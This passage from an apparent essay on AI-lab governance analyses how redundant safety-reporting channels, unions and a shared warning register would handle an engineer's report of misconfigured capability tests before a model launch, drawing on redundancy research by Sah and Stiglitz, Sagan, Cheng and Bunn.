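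These sums assume that receivers apply the same standard however many there are, but in Sah and Stiglitz's model they don't. A unit in a polyarchy knows that the other unit may already have rejected some of the projects it sees, so it demands stronger evidence than a unit in a hierarchy would. The engineer who found the wrong test settings could have the same trouble if she went to an evaluator after Compliance had turned her down, because the evaluator might wonder whether Compliance knew something that counted against her report.

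In one of Sah and Stiglitz's examples, a polyarchy still makes more money than a hierarchy whenever fewer than half the projects are good. The example assumes that a good project gains as much as a bad one loses and that the units adjust their standards. Most safety reports will probably turn out to be minor, so the example offers mild support for parallel channels. It doesn't cover cases where one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other.

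Sah and Stiglitz also point out that some rules require more communication than others. Two firms that can each launch a product don't need to talk to each other. But if either of two units can veto a project, each has to tell the other what it has vetoed. A lab in which either Compliance or an evaluator could hold a release would need a shared record of warnings, even if they investigated separately.

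### Channels that fail together

Suppose half of all reports end up with the same legal team, whichever channel they came through. In those cases both channels succeed or fail together, so two catch no more faults than one, which is 60%. In the other half, they catch 84%. The average is 72%, so the second channel adds 12 percentage points instead of 24.

The lab can't fix this by adding more channels. If half the reports still go to the legal team, even an unlimited number of channels would catch only 0.8 of the faults (half of 0.6 plus half of 1), while two fully independent channels would catch 0.84. If one office decides what happens to most of the reports, a lab with a hotline, an ombudsman, a staff council and an evaluator could be worse protected than a lab with two independent channels.

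An extra channel can also damage the others. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire, because each new guard might be working for the attackers (Sagan, 2004, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*). He compares the problem to choosing how many engines to put on an airliner (passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy*). Another engine can keep the aircraft flying if the rest fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Boeing calculated that two engines would be safer on its 777 than three or more.

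If a lab's hotline accidentally revealed who had complained, staff might also stop trusting Compliance, the evaluators and their elected representatives. A lab should be sure it can run a new channel securely before it opens one.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's reasoning with a computer simulation. Hiring more guards eventually reduced security when attackers could infiltrate the force and the site's capacity to supervise its guards did not grow. If guards also made less effort because they had more colleagues, infiltration did more damage. Ghaffarzadegan had no data on real guards, so the simulation shows only that the argument is consistent. He also cites critics who think Sagan exaggerated the dangers of redundancy.

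### Receivers who rely on each other

Unlike duplicate brakes on a car, people who share a job may leave it to each other, as Dash feared the health service's many overseers would. Suppose this happens with Compliance and an evaluator, so that each catches only 0.35 of the faults instead of 0.6. Together they catch 1 − 0.65², or about 0.58, slightly less than the 0.6 that one careful receiver would catch alone. To match that receiver, each would have to catch about 0.37.

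Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, works out when this happens. In his model, n people watch for an error that occurs with probability e. Each misses it with probability q, and if everyone misses it, each suffers a punishment B. Being careful takes effort, so the cost c(q) rises as q falls. Everyone chooses the level of care at which a little more effort would cost as much as it saved in expected punishment:

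e × qⁿ⁻¹ × B = −c′(q)

The left side is what a person gains by missing slightly fewer errors, and the right side is the extra effort needed. Each additional colleague makes the left side smaller, because somebody else will probably catch the error. As a result, everyone takes less care.

The effect on the group depends on how quickly the effort needed to reduce the miss rate rises. If each halving of the miss rate takes the same extra effort, people's reduced care exactly cancels the benefit of adding another person. Someone who misses 40 per cent of errors alone would miss about 63 per cent with a colleague, so the pair would still miss 40 per cent. An extra person helps if each halving takes more effort than the last and does harm if it takes less.

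Cheng assumes that everyone suffers the same punishment, whatever each person did. A lab can change this by recording who received each report and what they did about it, so that Compliance can't excuse itself by saying that the evaluator also knew.

It's easy to make redundancy look disastrous by choosing strong assumptions. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. By the sixth, nobody is doing anything. In reply, Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, assumed that each addition reduces every guard's effectiveness by a fixed percentage of what is left. The chance that at least one guard does the job is then very different:

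| Guards | Each addition takes 15 points off everyone (Sagan) | Each addition reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% (Bunn) | The same, by 5% (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two guards do better than one in every column, even Sagan's. The fall from 0.6 to 0.35 in the lab example is extreme by comparison. It could happen if nobody had clear responsibility, but a lab shouldn't expect it every time it adds a second channel. The case against adding a fifth or sixth channel is much stronger than the case against adding a second.

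Bunn found no public data on how much guards slacken, and he gives reasons why they might do the opposite. Guards who expect attackers to outnumber them may run away, but with enough colleagues they would stay and fight. An engineer who knows that an evaluator shares her concern may likewise argue harder for a delay.

A famous anecdote, however, suggests that adding reviewers can make a review less thorough. More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft before it crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that each reviewer was less thorough because there were so many. He doesn't show that a smaller group would have found the mistake. He also warns, more usefully for a lab, that dedicated workers get round safety measures that stop them doing their jobs. If researchers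 have to explain the same concern separately to four offices, many will just mention it to a friend.

Extra protection can also encourage people to take more risks. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, one of them a backup. The night before the launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer, Thiokol, warned that the cold might stop the main seal from working properly. Four senior Thiokol managers supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them of the backup, but the cold affected both seals.

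Others explain the decision differently. The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed procedures that had gradually made known risks seem acceptable. But people at a lab could easily reason as the managers did. Someone in charge of releasing a model might say that the evaluators would have spoken up if it were dangerous, without checking whether the evaluators had seen the relevant test.

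A board's need for several channels also depends on how far it trusts the people who run them. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a political leader who can give a task to one or several agencies, which may have their own aims. Extra agencies can help when the agencies' aims differ from hers. They help less if even one agency's aims are close to hers, and collective action problems may make several agencies less effective than one. She may not need a second agency if she can take the task away from the first.

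By this reasoning, a lab's board may need few other channels, because it can replace a Compliance team that hides bad news. The engineer can't replace anyone, so she needs another channel even if the board is satisfied with the existing one.

### Bargaining together or apart

Representative channels work mainly through bargaining power, so catch rates don't measure much of their effect. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, asked whether two groups of employees should form one union or two. They concluded that groups will organise together if they can replace each other (substitutes) and separately if they need each other to get the work done (complements).

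A simplified example shows why. Suppose a firm earns 100 when both groups of workers are working and nothing when neither is. A joint union can withdraw everyone, so it bargains over the whole 100 and gets half. A separate union can withdraw only its own members, so it gets half of what they add to the firm's earnings while the other group keeps working.

| | Firm's earnings with only one group at work | Two separate unions get | One joint union gets |
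|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 80 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 50 |
| Complements | 20 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 50 |

When the groups are substitutes, the firm can lose either one and still earn 80, so neither group has much of a threat on its own. When they are complements, each group has a strong threat on its own, because the firm loses most of its earnings if either walks out.

Safety testers at an AI lab are in a worse position than either of these groups, because a lab can usually release a model without them. If the lab would earn 95 without its testers and nothing without its engineers, a testers' union would get 2.5 and an engineers' union 50. A joint union would also get 50, which the two groups would have to share. The testers would gain a lot by joining the engineers, but the engineers would gain no money by letting them in, so the testers would have to rely on the engineers caring about safety.

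If no model could be released without the testers' signature, the lab would need both groups, and the testers would have bargaining power of their own. They could misuse it, for example by withholding a signature during a pay dispute, so the lab would need some way to overrule an unreasonable refusal.

Horn and Wolinsky also consider how a firm might interfere in the way its workers organise. In the example, the firm keeps 50 if its employees form one union. If they form two, it keeps 80 when the employees are substitutes and 20 when they are complements. An employer may therefore prefer one union or several, but its preference is a poor guide to what would be best for staff.

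Employers can play rival bodies off against each other. They can sign an agreement with the body that asks for the least and present it as what staff want. They can show test results to a friendly council and withhold them from a critical union. Or they can offer one group a pay rise if it stays out of another group's dispute over safety. The joint application at Google DeepMind reduced this risk but didn't remove it, because Prospect remains separate.

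The evidence on rival unions is old and concerns pay more than safety. Machin, Stewart and Van Reenen (1992), in *The Economic Effects of Multiple Unionism*, used a 1984 survey of British workplaces. Where several unions bargained separately, wages were higher, financial performance was worse and strikes of at least a day were more likely. The effects were concentrated in those workplaces, so the number of unions seems to have mattered less than whether they negotiated together. Horn and Wolinsky would predict the higher wages if the groups were complements, though well-paid workplaces may also differ in other ways. Dobson (1997), in *The Effects of Multi‐unionism*, still described the evidence for the usual complaints about having several unions as sparse.

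Unions at a lab could keep bargaining separately over pay while agreeing on a short list of safety demands that none of them would trade away. They could then negotiate that list together.

### A week before the launch

The engineer's case can illustrate these problems under different designs. Suppose she told an outside evaluator about the wrong settings on the day she found them. Two days later, the evaluator has confirmed the mistake and warns the lab that the new model may be much better at breaking into computer networks than described in the launch documents.

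The launch is now seven days away. Repeating the test properly takes four days, so someone has to order the repeat within three. The head of the testing team thinks a repeat is unnecessary because the model's safeguards would stop an attacker anyway. Only four people have seen the settings, so a careless question could identify the engineer.

### One elected body for everything

In the first design, staff elect a single council to deal with pay, grievances and safety, and the lab sends it every warning.

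The evaluator contacts the council's chair. If the council has a member who understands hacking tests and its rules allow an emergency meeting, it could take a position in a day or two. But staff may have elected most of the members to deal with pay, and if the warning arrives during annual pay talks, three days could easily pass before it takes one.

The matter would be hard to keep confidential. A whole council would discuss a mistake that only four people knew about, and its members work alongside those four every day. The council also represents the colleague who chose the wrong settings. If the lab tried to discipline him, the people investigating his mistake would also have to defend him.

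With a single council, management needs to win over only one body. It could offer the council a concession on pay in return for not insisting on a delay, the kind of trade managers described to Freeman and Lazear. Council members who own shares also have their own reason to want the launch to go ahead. But a council backed by a union could protect the engineer from retaliation better than a hotline could.

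The council would settle the disagreement between the evaluator and the testing team by a vote, so staff would give management a single answer and management couldn't pick the one it preferred. However, if six of eleven members believed the testing team, the evaluator's warning might not reach management, even if it was right.

The council could stop the launch only if the law or the company had given it a right of consent, and even German councils probably have no such right over releases. It could threaten a strike through a union, but a British union could hardly complete a lawful ballot within a week. In practice, the council would have to persuade the board.

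### Separate channels with no connection

The second design is closer to what some labs have now. The evaluator has a contact in the research department, Compliance runs an anonymous line, a union handles employment matters, and a committee of directors oversees safety. None of these four has to tell the others about a warning.

All the channels could start work on the first day. The evaluator writes to its contact, and the engineer also sends an anonymous message to Compliance. This design would be the fastest if either recipient could order a repeat of the test, but usually neither can. Compliance asks the research contact for a technical opinion, and he assumes from the request that Compliance has taken over the case. Each waits for the other until it is too late to repeat the test before the launch. Outsiders still don't know whether anyone at OpenAI connected the warning signs before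 the Hugging Face attack.

Separate channels protect confidentiality fairly well, since each receiver learns only some of the facts. But Compliance and the evaluator can't coordinate their questions, so if both ask for the same test's records on the same afternoon, the testing team will guess that one of the four people has complained.

It would be difficult for management to capture all these channels, but it could simply quote the favorable ones. For example, the evaluator might say that the lab should repeat the test, while Compliance says it has found no breach of the rules and the testing team says the safeguards are good enough. The executive in charge of the launch can truthfully quote Compliance and the testing team and leave out the evaluator. Compliance never examined whether the model was safe, but its answer may still reassure people who don't know that, much as the backup seal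 reassured Thiokol's managers.

The directors' safety committee might have the power to stop the launch, as OpenAI's does, but nobody has a duty to tell it. The engineer could contact California's Attorney General, who has no power to stop the launch. So there may be five ways to report a concern, none of which reliably reaches someone who can postpone the launch.

### Several entrances and one register

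The third design keeps the channels separate but links them through a single register of warnings. Parts of this design already appear in law or published proposals, such as the anonymous process in the 2024 "right to warn" letter, Jonas Schuett's plan for internal auditors to take concerns to the board, and the updates that California's SB 53 requires.

A lab could combine these ideas in a few rules:

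- Whoever receives a warning enters it in the register the same day, without the reporter's name. The reporter gets a number with which to check its progress.
- A named person must answer in writing by the end of the next day if a release is near.
- If the answer doesn't satisfy whoever entered the warning, they can send it straight to the board's safety committee.
- The committee's chair can hold a release for a few days. Only the full committee can extend the hold.
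- Internal audit and an outside evaluator each keep a copy of the register, so nobody can delete an entry unnoticed.

In the engineer's case, the evaluator enters the warning on the first day. The next day, the head of testing replies that the safeguards are sufficient. The evaluator disagrees and sends both views to the committee's chair, who orders the repeat on the third day. The results arrive just in time for a decision before the launch. If they were late, the chair could hold the release.

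The register stops Compliance and the research department from waiting for each other, because one named person has to answer. It also stops an executive from quoting only the favourable opinion, because the committee sees the disagreement and should record why it chose one side. The union or staff council can also enter warnings, and can defend the engineer if the lab tries to punish her.

A single register could, however, bring back the problem of the shared legal team. If one official can label a warning as minor or merge it with an old complaint, his mistakes make every channel fail at once, and the lab's catch rate falls back towards the 0.6 of a single channel. The channels should share a record, but each must be able to reach the committee without going through a single official.

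The register is also a serious confidentiality risk, because a leak would expose every warning at once. The lab can reduce the damage by keeping names and original messages at the entrances and recording only the technical claims in the register. That wouldn't completely protect the engineer, so the evaluator's entry should still be worded as a question about all recent hacking tests.

More entrances will produce more false alarms, so the first hold should be short. Suppose that either of two independent entrances can trigger a short hold, with the same rates as before, and that an independent review then confirms 90 per cent of the real faults and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the false alarms. The lab would catch 0.84 × 0.9, or about 0.76, of serious faults, and would impose long delays on 0.0975 × 0.1, or about 0.01, of sound releases. Both figures are better than those for one channel,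 but nearly one sound release in ten would face a short hold. A union that entered warnings just to gain leverage in a pay dispute could delay a release by a few days, but the committee could then let it go ahead.

The committee remains the weakest point. If its members depend on management or always defer to it, they can read a complete record of the evaluator's warning and approve the launch anyway. The register would at least show that they knew. The engineer would still need the right to go to a public authority, and no internal design should remove that right.

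This design would work best in the engineer's case, but only if the review is as independent as the calculation assumes and the chair answers within a day. A lab could check this with drills. Bunn recommends learning from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites, though he notes that guards know when a test is happening. With the board's permission, an evaluator could enter realistic but invented faults without telling the staff who handle them, then count how many reached someone able to hold a release. Fifty drills would measure a catch rate of 0.6 to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish it from 0.84 but not from 0.72, the rate for two channels that share a legal team half the time.
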